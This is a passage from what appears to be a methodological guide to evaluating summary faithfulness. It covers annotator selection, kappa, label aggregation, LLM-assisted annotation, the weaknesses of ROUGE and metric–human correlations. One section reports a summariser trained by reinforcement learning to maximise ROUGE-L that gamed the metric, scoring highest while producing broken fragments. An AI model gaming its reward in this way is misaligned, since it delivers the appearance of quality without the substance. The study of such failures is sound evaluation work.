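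A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether labeling summaries as machine-written makes annotators more careful or more suspicious. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) had 786 crowd workers rate articles and told only 406 of them whether and how AI had helped with the writing. An evaluator could do the same with summaries, some with known errors and some without. If workers who believed that a machine had written the summaries caught more of the known errors than the other workers did, the label would have made them more careful. If they also flagged more of the clean summaries, it would have made them more suspicious.

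### Choosing annotators

Authors know the definitions best and need no training, so they are useful for testing the rules and settling hard cases. But they are a poor choice as the only annotators in a comparison that includes their own system, because they have an interest in the result.

Trained annotators have less at stake but need preparation. *AraHalluEval* used three native Arabic speakers with a background in language analysis. They completed a training session and a pilot study, after which the researchers clarified the definitions and added examples of cases that look like errors but are not. The annotators for *Halluverse-M^3* also trained beforehand, and their average kappa was 0.83. But they compared an original text with an edited copy, which is easier than searching a whole article for the evidence behind a summary.

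Domain experts can recognise when a paraphrase changes a technical meaning. In *TracSum* (2025), one annotator with a medical background and one from language technology judged each medical summary and were told not to communicate. Annotators with different backgrounds can catch different faults, but their disagreements are harder to interpret because they may reflect a difference in knowledge rather than a mistake.

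Experts are expensive, so an evaluator may prefer to use them to select other annotators. For *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, five experts with doctorates each rated summaries of 20 documents in their own field. Crowd workers then rated the same summaries and qualified only if their scores on each of four qualities correlated at 0.65 or higher with the expert's. Of 787 candidates, 167 passed. During the study, the researchers repeated 5% of the samples to check whether workers gave the same answers twice, and excluded anyone whose ratings differed too much from the others'.

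Each field had only one expert, so the strict selection test also rejected candidates who disagreed with that expert for good reasons. Excluding people who disagree with the group raises the agreement figures by design, and the published figures, all at or above 0.70, cover only the annotations that were kept. A study that removes annotators should report how many it removed and what the agreement was before their removal.

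### The hotel summaries

*Real-World Summarization* shows that crowdsourcing can go badly despite reasonable precautions. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood wanted to find errors in hotel highlights, short promotional summaries that a language model wrote from hotel descriptions. They recruited 124 native English speakers from Britain and the United States, all with approval rates above 90% on earlier tasks. They also ran three pilot studies to test the instructions and the time required.

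Each worker marked errors in eight highlights, and two workers saw each of the 496 pairs of description and highlight. Each worker also got two attention checks, which were highlights with an obvious error, such as a view across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Workers earned £8 an hour, plus a bonus of £4.60 an hour if they passed both checks. The whole exercise cost almost £800.

Only 24% of the workers passed. Discarding everyone else's work would have raised the cost per annotation from £0.80 to about £3.40. It would also have left about 58% of the pairs with no annotation, if passing workers were spread evenly. The researchers kept the full set but acknowledged its poor quality.

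Many workers marked correct text as errors. According to the full set of annotations, 58% of the highlights were free of errors, 20% contained something that the description did not mention, 19% took information out of context and 7% contradicted the description. But when experts from the hotel-booking company reviewed 20 marked passages of each type, slightly over half contained no error. Long descriptions made the problem worse. The researchers had encouraged workers in the instructions to use the search function, but they suspect that workers who could not quickly find a fact in the description marked it as an error.

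The true error rate was therefore probably lower than 42%, but halving that figure would not correct it, because the review covered equal numbers of each error type although contradictions were much rarer than the others. The review also included only passages that workers had marked, so it could not show how many errors they had missed.

The researchers then estimated how much harm the 60 reviewed passages could do to the business:

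| Likely effect | Passages |
|---|---|
| None, because there was no error | 32 |
| Low: customers are unlikely to complain | 13 |
| Medium: customers may complain but not ask for compensation | 13 |
| High: customers may want compensation, or the company's reputation may suffer | 2 |

Only 2 of the 28 real errors were serious. Contradictions were the most likely to have a larger effect, followed by information missing from the description.

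Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks with long inputs and potentially subjective judgments. That may be too broad, since the 167 workers who passed the test for *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* rated summaries of very long documents with good agreement. They took that test before starting, whereas the checks in the hotel study were part of the main task, and most workers failed them. A short paid test, with answers experts had already agreed on, would have revealed the problem before most of the money was spent.

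A check with an obvious error shows whether a worker is paying attention, but not whether the worker can find a subtle error. It also can't expose someone who marks everything as an error. Evaluators should therefore include a few summaries with realistic errors, and a few clean ones whose facts are hard to find in the source.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

To see how kappa corrects for chance agreement, suppose that annotators A and B each label 100 summaries:

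| | B: faulty | B: clean |
|---|---|---|
| A: faulty | 20 | 10 |
| A: clean | 5 | 65 |

They agree on 85 of the 100, so observed agreement is 0.85. A calls 30% of the summaries faulty and B calls 25% faulty. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would say "faulty" 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the time and both would say "clean" 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.60, and

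kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

The annotators achieved 62.5% of the possible improvement over chance agreement. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example with similar numbers. Two annotators checked 269 sentences from AI-written news summaries and agreed on 87% of them, with a kappa of 0.67.

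Kappa depends on how common errors are. The two annotators in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* agreed less often, on 84% of cases, but their kappa was slightly higher, at 0.68. From the kappa formula, chance agreement works out to about 50% in their study and 61% in Xia and colleagues' study. When nearly all summaries are clean, two people who mostly answer "clean" will agree very often even if neither is skilled at finding errors, so the same rate of agreement gives a lower kappa.

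The effect can be large. Suppose two annotators each catch 80% of faulty summaries and wrongly flag 5% of clean ones, independently of each other. If a quarter of the summaries are faulty, the annotators will agree on 85% of all summaries, with a kappa of 0.58. If only 5% are faulty, agreement will rise to 89% but kappa will fall to 0.33, even though the annotators are just as accurate. As summarisers improve and errors become rarer, evaluators should expect lower kappas even from careful annotators.

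A study should therefore publish the full two-by-two table along with kappa, so that readers can calculate agreement on the faulty summaries alone. In the example, A and B gave 55 "faulty" labels between them, and 40 of these (73%) were on summaries that both had flagged. For "clean" labels the figure is 90%. The table also shows whether one annotator is stricter. A flagged ten summaries that B accepted, and B flagged five that A accepted, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

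The agreement figure should date from before any discussion, since people who talk until they agree will always end up at 100%.

### Combining several annotators' labels

When annotators disagree, the evaluator still has to give each summary one label, and the rule for doing so can change the error rate considerably. In the example above, 20% of the summaries count as faulty if both annotators have to find an error, and 35% if one is enough. If a third person settles the 15 disagreements, the rate could be anywhere from 20% to 35%.

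Three annotators can decide by majority vote. The next table uses the same imaginary annotators, who catch 80% of faulty summaries and wrongly flag 5% of clean ones.

| Rule for calling a summary faulty | Measured rate if 25% are faulty | Measured rate if 5% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| A single annotator flags it | 24% | 9% |
| At least one of three flags it | 35% | 19% |
| At least two of three flag it | 23% | 5% |
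| All three flag it | 13% | 3% |

The majority vote comes closest overall. Requiring all three annotators to agree misses about half of the faulty summaries, while accepting a single flag produces many false alarms, especially when errors are rare. With real annotators, a majority vote will miss more than the table shows, because subtle errors are hard for everyone and the annotators' judgments are therefore not fully independent.

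Accepting any flag is still a good way to find summaries to recheck. An adjudicator, also blind to the system, can then read every flagged summary and make the final decision. Xia and colleagues adjudicated the disagreements among their 269 sentences, after which one of the two annotators labelled the remaining 611 alone. This saves annotation time, but most of the final labels then depend on one person's habits. For *Halluverse-M^3*, the two annotators discussed each disputed label until they agreed. Discussion can bring up evidence that one person overlooked, though the more confident person may also win the argument. Neither method corrects errors that both annotators missed, so the adjudicator should also read a random sample of the summaries that both called clean.

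An evaluator can also keep the individual votes instead of merging them into a majority label. In an earlier study, Schmidtová and colleagues had 30 people judge each of 120 hotel highlights, and 19 to 22 people per highlight remained after an attention check. The researchers reported the share who saw an error and treated disagreement as a sign that a case was doubtful. This method preserves more information than a majority label, but it requires many annotators and does not give a simple error rate.

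### Annotators who consult language models

Some researchers let annotators consult language models when the sources are long. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) did so in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, which tested summaries of conversations up to 32,000 tokens long. For 120 of the summaries, one group of three graduate students matched summary sentences to the key facts of the conversation, and a second group of three checked whether the conversation supported each fact in the summary. The students did not see any model's labels at the start. In difficult cases, they could consult language models, but they had to ask at least three and then decide for themselves.

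Models can help annotators because a model can find a line deep in a long transcript that a tired reader would miss, and asking three models makes it less likely that one model's mistake will mislead the annotator. Agreement was good, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.86 for matching and 0.63 for checking support. But some of that agreement could come from the models, because annotators who ask similar models the same question tend to get the same answer.

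A bigger difficulty is that Zhou and colleagues used the labels to choose a judge for the whole study. They took the majority vote as correct and measured how well seven language models reproduced it. If the student annotators followed the models in some hard cases, the test partly compared language models with one another. Suppose a test has 1,000 facts, and most models make the same mistake on 30 of them. If the annotators accept that mistake, a judge that shares it gains three percentage points of accuracy, and a judge that gets those facts right loses three. The annotators were most likely to ask for help with hard cases, which are also the most informative for testing judges. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many labels this affected.

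They used a model's judgments more directly when building their list of key facts. Gemini 3 Pro proposed facts and then rejected 4,759 of them. Four authors reviewed the rejected facts alongside the model's reasons for rejecting them, and restored the 1,659 that they unanimously considered important. Seeing only reasons to reject the facts may have led them to restore fewer than they would have otherwise.

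Evaluators who let annotators consult a model should have them record a label first, and should keep both that label and the final one. They can then check whether LLM judges rank differently when tested against the unaided labels. The models that annotators consult should come from different families than the judges under test, although models from different companies can still share mistakes. Assistance does less harm if the labels serve only to estimate a summariser's error rate, provided that annotators find the supporting passage in the source rather than rely on the model's answer.

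## How ROUGE can reward a wrong or broken summary

ROUGE is much faster than human annotation, but a summary can score well on it without being true or even readable. For example, the reference summary "the fda approved the ebola vaccine in 2019", based on the vaccine text from the FRANK study, has eight words and seven pairs of adjacent words. The table gives the F1 scores of four possible system summaries, with the number of matches in brackets.

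| System summary | Fault | ROUGE-1 (words) | ROUGE-2 (pairs) | ROUGE-L (longest series) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the fda rejected the ebola vaccine in 2019 | false | 0.875 (7) | 0.71 (5) | 0.875 (7) |
| regulators cleared a vaccine against ebola in 2019 | none | 0.50 (4) | 0.14 (1) | 0.375 (3) |
| the fda the ebola vaccine in 2019 | no verb | 0.93 (7) | 0.77 (5) | 0.93 (7) |
| 2019 in vaccine ebola the approved fda the | reversed | 1.00 (8) | 0 (0) | 0.375 (3) |

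The false summary loses only one match, for "rejected", and easily beats the correct paraphrase on all three scores. The summary without a verb scores even higher because all seven of its words match, so its precision is 7/7 and its recall is 7/8. Leaving out "approved" breaks two word pairs, but the other words stay in order.

The reversed summary has a perfect ROUGE-1 score. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L penalize it, because no pair of adjacent words survives the reversal and the longest series of words in the right order has only three, such as "the fda the". These two scores therefore detect scrambled word order but not a missing verb. This helps little in practice, since Huang and colleagues recorded no word-order errors in 1,500 summaries.

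ROUGE can reward a wrong or broken summary because it gives every word the same weight, gives no credit for different wording, and compares the summary with the reference instead of the source.

### One wrong word costs little

If the system summary and the reference both have n words, each matching word adds 100/n points to the ROUGE-1 score. One wrong word lowers the score by 12.5 points in the eight-word example, but by only 1.8 points at 56 words, the average length of a CNN/DailyMail reference. This helps explain how Bottom-Up could lead Pointer-Generator on ROUGE-1 even though its share of inaccurate summaries was 20 percentage points higher. If each of those extra inaccurate summaries lost one match, Bottom-Up's average score would fall by about 0.4 points, much less than its 1.7-point lead.

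Meaningless words can even raise the score. F1 is equal to

2M ÷ (S + R)

where M is the number of matches, S the length of the system summary and R the length of the reference. Adding a word raises the expected score if the word's chance of matching is greater than M ÷ (S + R), which is half the current F1. For a summary with a ROUGE-1 of 40, a 20% chance is enough. Common words such as "in" and "and" can pass that test without adding anything to the summary.

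Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, tested the effect of training a summariser to maximise ROUGE. They compared three versions of their model. They trained the first in the usual way, to imitate reference summaries, and the second by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward, in this case a higher ROUGE-L score. The third combined the two methods. Five crowd workers then rated each version's summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which version had written them.

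| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.3 | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.2 | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.9 | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version trained only on the reward had the highest scores on both ROUGE measures and the lowest ratings for both qualities. Its most common fault was ending a summary with a run of short, broken sentences. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button opened well but broke down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and ended with the single word "And". That summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 and 44.0 for the other two versions.

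Even the final "And" counted as a match, because the reference contains one "and". The summary also included the fragment "Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain" right after a sentence about Button. All seven words appear in the reference, but there Hamilton, not Button, finished ahead of Rosberg.

This is an extreme case, because a system trained to maximise ROUGE will exploit ROUGE's weaknesses more than an ordinary one. The combined version also beat the imitation version on both ROUGE and human ratings, so a higher score can come with better writing. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

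### Correct rewording costs more

In the vaccine example, the false word lowered ROUGE-1 by 12.5 points and the harmless paraphrase lowered it by 50. Differences in wording lower scores just as much in real summaries. *References Matter* scored human summaries against other human summaries of the same document, using three collections with several references per document. The average ROUGE-L was only 28.5 for CNN/DailyMail articles, 27.5 for GUMSum, which covers 12 genres, and 24.9 for very short summaries from DUC 2004.

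The GUMSum human summaries scored low because people had chosen different words and details, not because the summaries were inaccurate. Three students rated them 4.48 out of 5 for consistency with the source, the same as summaries from the language model Claude 3.5.

For the CNN/DailyMail articles, the highest- and lowest-scoring human summaries of the same article were about 35 ROUGE-1 points apart on average. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a summary is flawed.

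### Unsupported additions can raise the score

Using ROUGE assumes that the reference is correct, which is a poor assumption for XSum. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check 500 references and four systems' summaries of the same articles. The table gives the share of summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one of the same words as unsupported by the article.

| Summaries | Any unsupported word | Extrinsic (added) | Intrinsic (misrepresented) |
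|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 76.9% | 73.1% | 7.4% |
| BERTS2S | 73.1% | 64.1% | 16.9% |
| Pointer-Generator | 75.3% | 63.3% | 19.9% |
| TConvS2S | 78.5% | 71.5% | 17.7% |
| TranS2S | 79.3% | 68.1% | 19.1% |

By this measure the references were about as unfaithful as the systems' summaries. The journalists rarely misrepresented the article, but they added information that was not in it even more often than the systems did. Their additions were presumably true, while more than 90% of the systems' were false. ROUGE does not measure that difference, and any addition, true or false, counts toward the score if the reference contains the same words.

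The article about Zac Goldsmith shows how this works. Its reference is the opening sentence of BBC News' *Zac Goldsmith chosen as Conservative London mayoral candidate*, which has Goldsmith contesting "the 2016 London mayoral election for the Conservatives". The rest of the article does not give the year. Three of the systems' summaries scored as follows:

| System | Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
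|---|---|---|---|
| BERTS2S | "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election" (the whole summary) | 66.7 | 40.0 |
| Pointer-Generator | "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London", followed by a phrase about electing a Conservative MP | 45.7 | 6.1 |
| GPT-Tuned | Conservative "Zac Goldwin" makes a bid "to become Labour's candidate in the 2016 London mayoral election" | 42.4 | 25.8 |

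The faithful summary correctly has the highest ROUGE score. But Pointer-Generator's summary still scored 45.7 with the wrong first name, the wrong party and an election victory that had not happened. The scoring program reduces words to their stems, so "elected" even counts as a match for "election".

Removing "2016", which the article does not support, and recounting the matches would lower GPT-Tuned's ROUGE-1 from 42.4 to 37.5 and its ROUGE-2 from 25.8 to 13.3. Adding "2016" to the BERTS2S summary would raise its ROUGE-1 from 66.7 to 71.4. Adding "with 70% of votes" instead, which the article does report, would lower the score from 66.7 to 58.1 because the reference leaves out the vote share.

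Making XSum summaries more faithful can lower their ROUGE scores. In *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021), Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe a program that finds names and numbers in a summary that are missing from the article and replaces them with others of the same type from the article. The program changed 1,510 summaries from a system called BART. In a sample of 95, the share that experts judged faithful rose from 23.8% to 59.5%, but ROUGE-L across all 1,510 fell from 38.6 to 36.6. Chen and colleagues blame the references, which contain some of the same unsupported details as the original summaries.

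Part of that drop was justified, because the program sometimes chose the wrong replacement. For example, it changed Helmut Kohl's age at death from 87 to 39. After correction, 29% of the sample misrepresented something in the article, up from 2%.

For each article, Maynez and colleagues used an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, to choose the best-supported of the four systems' unedited summaries. Compared with using BERTS2S alone, this raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% to 31.5% but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 35.9. The other three systems had much lower ROUGE scores than BERTS2S, so choosing their summaries was likely to lower the score.

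The references also affect what a system learns. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), crowd workers judged 97% of the XSum summaries from an early instruction-following version of GPT-3 to be faithful. The figure fell to 77% after the model saw five XSum references as examples. The workers judged only 37% of the XSum references to be faithful, compared with 84% on CNN/DailyMail. Unsupported additions in the references should therefore distort ROUGE much less on CNN/DailyMail.

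Comparing the summary with the source would stop ROUGE from rewarding the reference's additions, but many errors would still go unpenalized. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) inserted one, two or three factual errors into XSum reference summaries and calculated ROUGE against the articles. Wrong names and other entities lowered ROUGE-1 slightly, from 10.6 with no errors to 10.3 with three. Other kinds of error raised it to 10.9. ROUGE-2 fell, but by only 0.04 points. (All the scores are low because an article is far longer than a one-sentence summary.) In one summary about Scotland's renewable energy output, changing "increased" to "decreased" reversed the meaning but did not affect ROUGE-L.

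### Does ROUGE at least measure content?

ROUGE is meant to measure content, not to check facts, and evaluators can check faithfulness separately. However, ROUGE measures content only indirectly.

In *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, Deutsch and Roth (2020) examined the word matches that ROUGE-1 counts. They used summaries from a 2008 evaluation campaign in which experts had marked the phrases that expressed the same information in a system summary and a reference. On average, at most 25% of the matches linked such phrases. The rest linked words that happened to occur in both texts, often topic words or common words like "the". Deutsch and Roth concluded that ROUGE mostly measures whether two summaries discuss the same topic.

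The false vaccine summary fits this account. Four of its seven matches are topic words ("fda", "ebola", "vaccine" and "2019"), and the other three are "the" (twice) and "in". The only mismatch is the verb.

Shared topics can still be a useful clue to shared content. Deutsch and Roth compared Pointer-Generator with a newer system on CNN/DailyMail. The newer system had a higher ROUGE-1 score (41.9 versus 39.2) and also matched more of the references' combinations of subject, verb and object (7.1 versus 5.8), which are closer to actual statements. Both measures ranked the systems in the same order, although the low scores on the second show that neither system shared many complete statements with the references.

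Using more references does not necessarily fix the problem either. Suppose the vaccine text had a second reference, "regulators cleared an ebola vaccine in 2019". If each summary is scored against its closest reference, the correct paraphrase's ROUGE-1 rises from 0.50 to 0.80, but the false summary keeps its 0.875 because an extra reference can never lower a summary's best score. Averaging over the two references narrows the gap, but the false summary still scores higher, with 0.70 against 0.65 for the correct one.

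More references make ROUGE rankings more stable. *References Matter* ranked the same systems repeatedly with different references and found that the ROUGE rankings often disagreed when each article had only one. On CNN/DailyMail articles, ROUGE needed five to ten references to be about as stable as BERTScore was with one, when each summary was scored against its best-matching reference. Averaging the scores across references worked better than taking the best match, especially with many references. But a stable ranking can still be wrong, and few datasets have more than one reference per article.

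Freelance writers can supply better references at low cost. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, they wrote new summaries at $4 each, and crowd workers judged 93% of a sample to be faithful, compared with 64% of the original references across the two datasets.

Language models can write references more cheaply. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original references with summaries from two large models. ROUGE-L's system rankings then agreed more closely with human rankings for relevance, especially on XSum, but agreement on coherence fell on that dataset. The paper did not test whether the new references made ROUGE better at detecting unfaithful summaries. With accurate references, ROUGE would no longer reward summaries for repeating a journalist's unsupported additions, but it would not penalize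 a wrong verb more heavily. In the vaccine example, the reference was accurate and the summary with "rejected" still scored 0.875.

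## How closely overlap scores follow human judgments

Invented examples show that ROUGE can favour a false summary. To find out how often this happens in practice, researchers have people judge real summaries, score the same summaries with ROUGE, and calculate how closely the two agree. On news articles, ROUGE has followed human judgments of faithfulness only weakly. Word overlap followed human judgments much more closely in a study of hotel summaries that compared each summary with its source instead of a reference.

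### Correlation for summaries and for systems

Researchers usually express the agreement as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. A positive correlation means that summaries with higher scores tend to get better judgments, and 0 means that there is no such tendency. Three versions are common:

- Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores x and the judgments y follow a straight line. With x̄ and ȳ as the averages, r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²).
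- Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so only the order matters.
- Kendall correlation compares every possible pair. It is the number of pairs that the metric and people put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. (Some versions correct for ties.)

In the Summary Loop study, ROUGE-1 scores were 41.2 for Bottom-Up, 39.5 for Pointer-Generator and 37.7 for Summary Loop, and the shares of their summaries without an inaccuracy were 69%, 89% and 76%. The Pearson correlation between the scores and the shares is −0.33, and the Spearman correlation is −0.50. The two rankings agree on only one of the three pairs of systems (Pointer-Generator ahead of Summary Loop), so the Kendall correlation is (1 − 2) ÷ 3 = −0.33. Three systems are far too few to judge ROUGE by, but they show that the coefficients can differ on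 the same data.

This is a system-level correlation, because each system contributes one average score and one average judgment. A summary-level correlation uses a score and a judgment for every summary. Choosing between two summarisers requires a metric with a high system-level correlation, while filtering out bad summaries requires one with a high summary-level correlation. System-level correlations are often higher because averaging over many summaries removes much of the random variation, though it does not remove a consistent preference for one system's style.

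### How pooling can inflate a correlation

A summary-level correlation can be misleading if it combines summaries from different systems or datasets. Suppose that people rate four summaries from each of two datasets on a 100-point scale. In the first dataset, the summaries have a ROUGE-1 of 36 or 44 and a rating of 70 or 90, in all four combinations. In the second, they have a ROUGE-1 of 16 or 24 and a rating of 10 or 30, also in all four combinations. The correlation is 0 within each dataset but 0.88 across all eight summaries, because the first dataset has both higher scores and higher ratings.

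The same can happen with real data, since CNN/DailyMail summaries tend to have both higher ROUGE scores and fewer errors than XSum summaries. Pagnoni and colleagues saw a similar effect in the FRANK collection with FEQA, a metric that checks whether questions have the same answers in a summary and its source. FEQA's scores seemed to rise with the human judgments over the whole collection, but the trend was almost flat within the output of a single system on a single dataset.

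Partial correlation removes this effect in three steps:

1. Group the summaries by system and dataset.
2. Subtract the group's average score from each score, and the group's average judgment from each judgment.
3. Calculate the correlation between what remains.

The partial correlation is 0 in the invented example, and FEQA's was 0.00 in FRANK. Partial correlation doesn't measure whether a metric identifies the better system, so it is the wrong test for someone who only wants to rank systems.

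### Faithfulness in news summaries

Kryściński and colleagues tested ROUGE on summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, each summarized by ten abstractive and three extractive systems. They averaged the ratings of five people for each summary. With one reference per article, the Pearson correlation between ROUGE and the consistency ratings was at most 0.08. Adding references did not help, and with ten the correlation was at most 0.03.

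A lack of errors cannot explain these figures, since the researchers had found errors in 30% of the abstractive summaries they sampled. They thought some of these errors were excusable but many were serious. In one article, a teacher named Brady Olson tackled a 16-year-old gunman at his school. The summary wrongly stated that Olson had opened fire.

The researchers also compared how ROUGE and the raters ranked the systems. For consistency, the Kendall correlation was about 0.27, which means that ROUGE and the raters put about 64% of pairs of systems in the same order, ignoring ties. For the three extractive systems alone, it was 0.48. A single ranking of three systems can't produce that value, so the published figures must be averages over many rankings, presumably one for each article. Ranking by article would also explain why these figures are higher than the Pearson ones. Some references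 are harder to match than others, which raises or lowers every system's ROUGE score on an article without changing the quality of the summaries. Ranking the systems within each article removes this variation.

Three other studies give summary-level results:

- Maynez and colleagues compared several metrics, including their entailment model, with their annotators' labels for XSum summaries.
- Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, tested their own question-answering metric, QAGS, on 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries from Bottom-Up and 239 XSum summaries from BART. Three workers gave each sentence a yes/no label, and a summary's score was the share of its sentences that the majority accepted. Each dataset had only one system, so differences between systems could not inflate the correlations.
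- Pagnoni and colleagues calculated partial correlations for the 2,250 summaries in FRANK. Their metrics included FactCC, a classifier trained on artificial errors, and a version of BERTScore that compares the summary with the source.

| Study and dataset | Coefficient | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Highest other metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues, XSum | Spearman | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.43 (entailment) |
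| Wang and colleagues, CNN/DailyMail | Pearson | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.55 (QAGS) |
| Wang and colleagues, XSum | Pearson | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.17 (QAGS) |
| Pagnoni and colleagues, CNN/DailyMail | Partial Pearson | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.36 (FactCC) |
| Pagnoni and colleagues, XSum | Partial Pearson | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.18 (BERTScore with the source) |

Over both datasets in FRANK, the partial correlations with human judgments were 0.12 to 0.14 for the three versions of ROUGE, 0.20 for FactCC and 0.27 for BERTScore. On XSum alone, ROUGE-2's Pearson correlation was close to that of the best metric and higher than FactCC's, which was only 0.07. However, FactCC had a higher Spearman correlation on XSum, at 0.25 compared with 0.14 for ROUGE-2.

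### What a correlation of 0.14 means

The square of a Pearson correlation is the share of the variation in human judgments that a linear fit to the metric explains. For ROUGE-1, this share is about 2% in FRANK and 8% in the better of Wang and colleagues' two results. QAGS, with a correlation of 0.55, explains about 30%.

A correlation also implies how often the metric would pick the more faithful of two summaries. If scores and judgments both follow bell curves, the probability is

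½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of 0.14 gives 54%, and 0.29 gives 59%, where guessing would give 50%. Real judgments have many ties and do not follow a bell curve, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

The estimates are also uncertain. With 235 summaries, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.29 runs from about 0.17 to 0.40. The interval for the XSum correlation of 0.13 runs from just above zero to 0.25.

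Noise in the human labels may explain part of ROUGE's weak correlation with them, since inconsistent labels lower the correlation for any metric. Wang and colleagues found that agreement between workers (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.51 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.34 on XSum. Noise cannot explain all of the weakness, though, because other metrics did much better with the same labels. The entailment model in Maynez and colleagues' study had more than twice ROUGE-1's correlation, even though it was trained on pairs of single sentences rather than on articles and summaries.

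Wang and colleagues' XSum result is especially unfavourable to ROUGE. For the human evaluation, they put the reference sentence back into the article, so details found only in that sentence counted as supported. This should have helped ROUGE, which rewards those details, but ROUGE-1's correlation with human judgments was still only 0.13.

The same metric can correlate very differently with human judgments in different studies. On CNN/DailyMail summaries, the correlation for ROUGE-1 ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, and the correlation for QAGS fell from 0.55 in its developers' study to 0.13 in FRANK. Part of the QAGS drop may be because FRANK used 10 questions per summary. Wang and colleagues normally used 20, and their correlation fell to 0.41 when they used 10. It is therefore safer to compare metrics within one study than to compare figures from different papers.

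### Which errors affect the score

Pagnoni and colleagues also tested which errors each metric responds to. They left out one group of errors at a time and recalculated the correlation. If it fell, the metric had been responding to that group.

ROUGE-L was mainly sensitive to a group of errors that combines information from outside the article with grammar so bad that the meaning is lost. It correlated negatively with errors in relations, entities and circumstances, and only weakly with errors in links between sentences. This fits how ROUGE counts matches, since an invented detail is often missing from the reference too. A summary that swaps two people's roles, however, can keep all of the reference's words.

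BERTScore had the same weakness, although it compared the summary with the source. Most of its higher correlation came from the group of errors that includes outside information, and it did poorly at finding wrong relations and entities. FactCC was the best metric at finding those.

### Ranking whole systems

Researchers mostly use ROUGE to compare systems, so its system-level correlation matters more to them. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) studied two collections of human judgments on CNN/DailyMail summaries. SummEval has relevance ratings for 16 systems, and REALSumm has scores for 25 systems based on how much of the reference's content a summary contains. Both sets of scores measure content, not faithfulness.

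Over all pairs of systems, ROUGE's Kendall correlation with human judgments was 0.45 on SummEval and 0.73 on REALSumm. This means ROUGE put about 73% and 87% of pairs in the same order as the human scores. REALSumm may favour ROUGE because its human scores also depend on the reference summary.

Many of those pairs were easy, however, because the systems were 5 or 10 ROUGE points apart. Deutsch and colleagues surveyed recent papers and found that the average reported improvement on CNN/DailyMail was only 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. When they kept only pairs of systems within 0.5 points of each other, the correlation fell to 0.08 on SummEval and 0.0 on REALSumm. BERTScore's correlation on SummEval also fell, from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 for the closest fifth.

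The figures for close pairs are imprecise. SummEval's 16 systems form 120 pairs, and in about 24 of them the two systems' scores were within 0.5 points of each other. A correlation of 0.08 means that ROUGE ordered roughly 13 of these pairs correctly and 11 incorrectly. Reversing the order of one pair would change the correlation by about 0.08. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be too few human judgments to separate such similar systems. They estimate that if people judged summaries of 100 new articles, the resulting system ranking would have a Kendall correlation of only 0.80 to 0.85 with the original.

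Deutsch and colleagues also made the estimates more precise without collecting more human judgments. Earlier studies had calculated each system's ROUGE score from only the 100 or so summaries that people had judged. Using the full test set of 11,490 articles instead removed about 99% of the variance in the automatic scores. The confidence intervals for the correlations became 51% narrower on SummEval and 16% narrower on REALSumm. The remaining uncertainty comes largely from the human judgments.

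The XSum results from Maynez and colleagues show a similar pattern for faithfulness:

| System | ROUGE-1 | Faithful summaries |
|---|---|---|
| BERTS2S | 38.4 | 26.9% |
| TranS2S | 32.3 | 20.7% |
| TConvS2S | 30.9 | 21.5% |
| Pointer-Generator | 30.0 | 24.7% |

BERTS2S had by far the highest ROUGE score and was also the most faithful. The other three systems had ROUGE scores within 2.3 points of one another, and their order by ROUGE was the reverse of their order by faithfulness. Across all four systems, ROUGE and faithfulness give the same order for three of the six pairs, so the Kendall correlation is 0. The ROUGE differences among the lower three were not statistically significant, so their ROUGE order was unreliable.

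Deutsch and colleagues still expect steady gains in ROUGE over several years to produce better summaries, even if many individual gains are not real. That is reasonable for content, which their data measured. It may not hold for faithfulness, because Bottom-Up scored higher on ROUGE than Pointer-Generator even though Pointer-Generator was more accurate.

### Medical reviews

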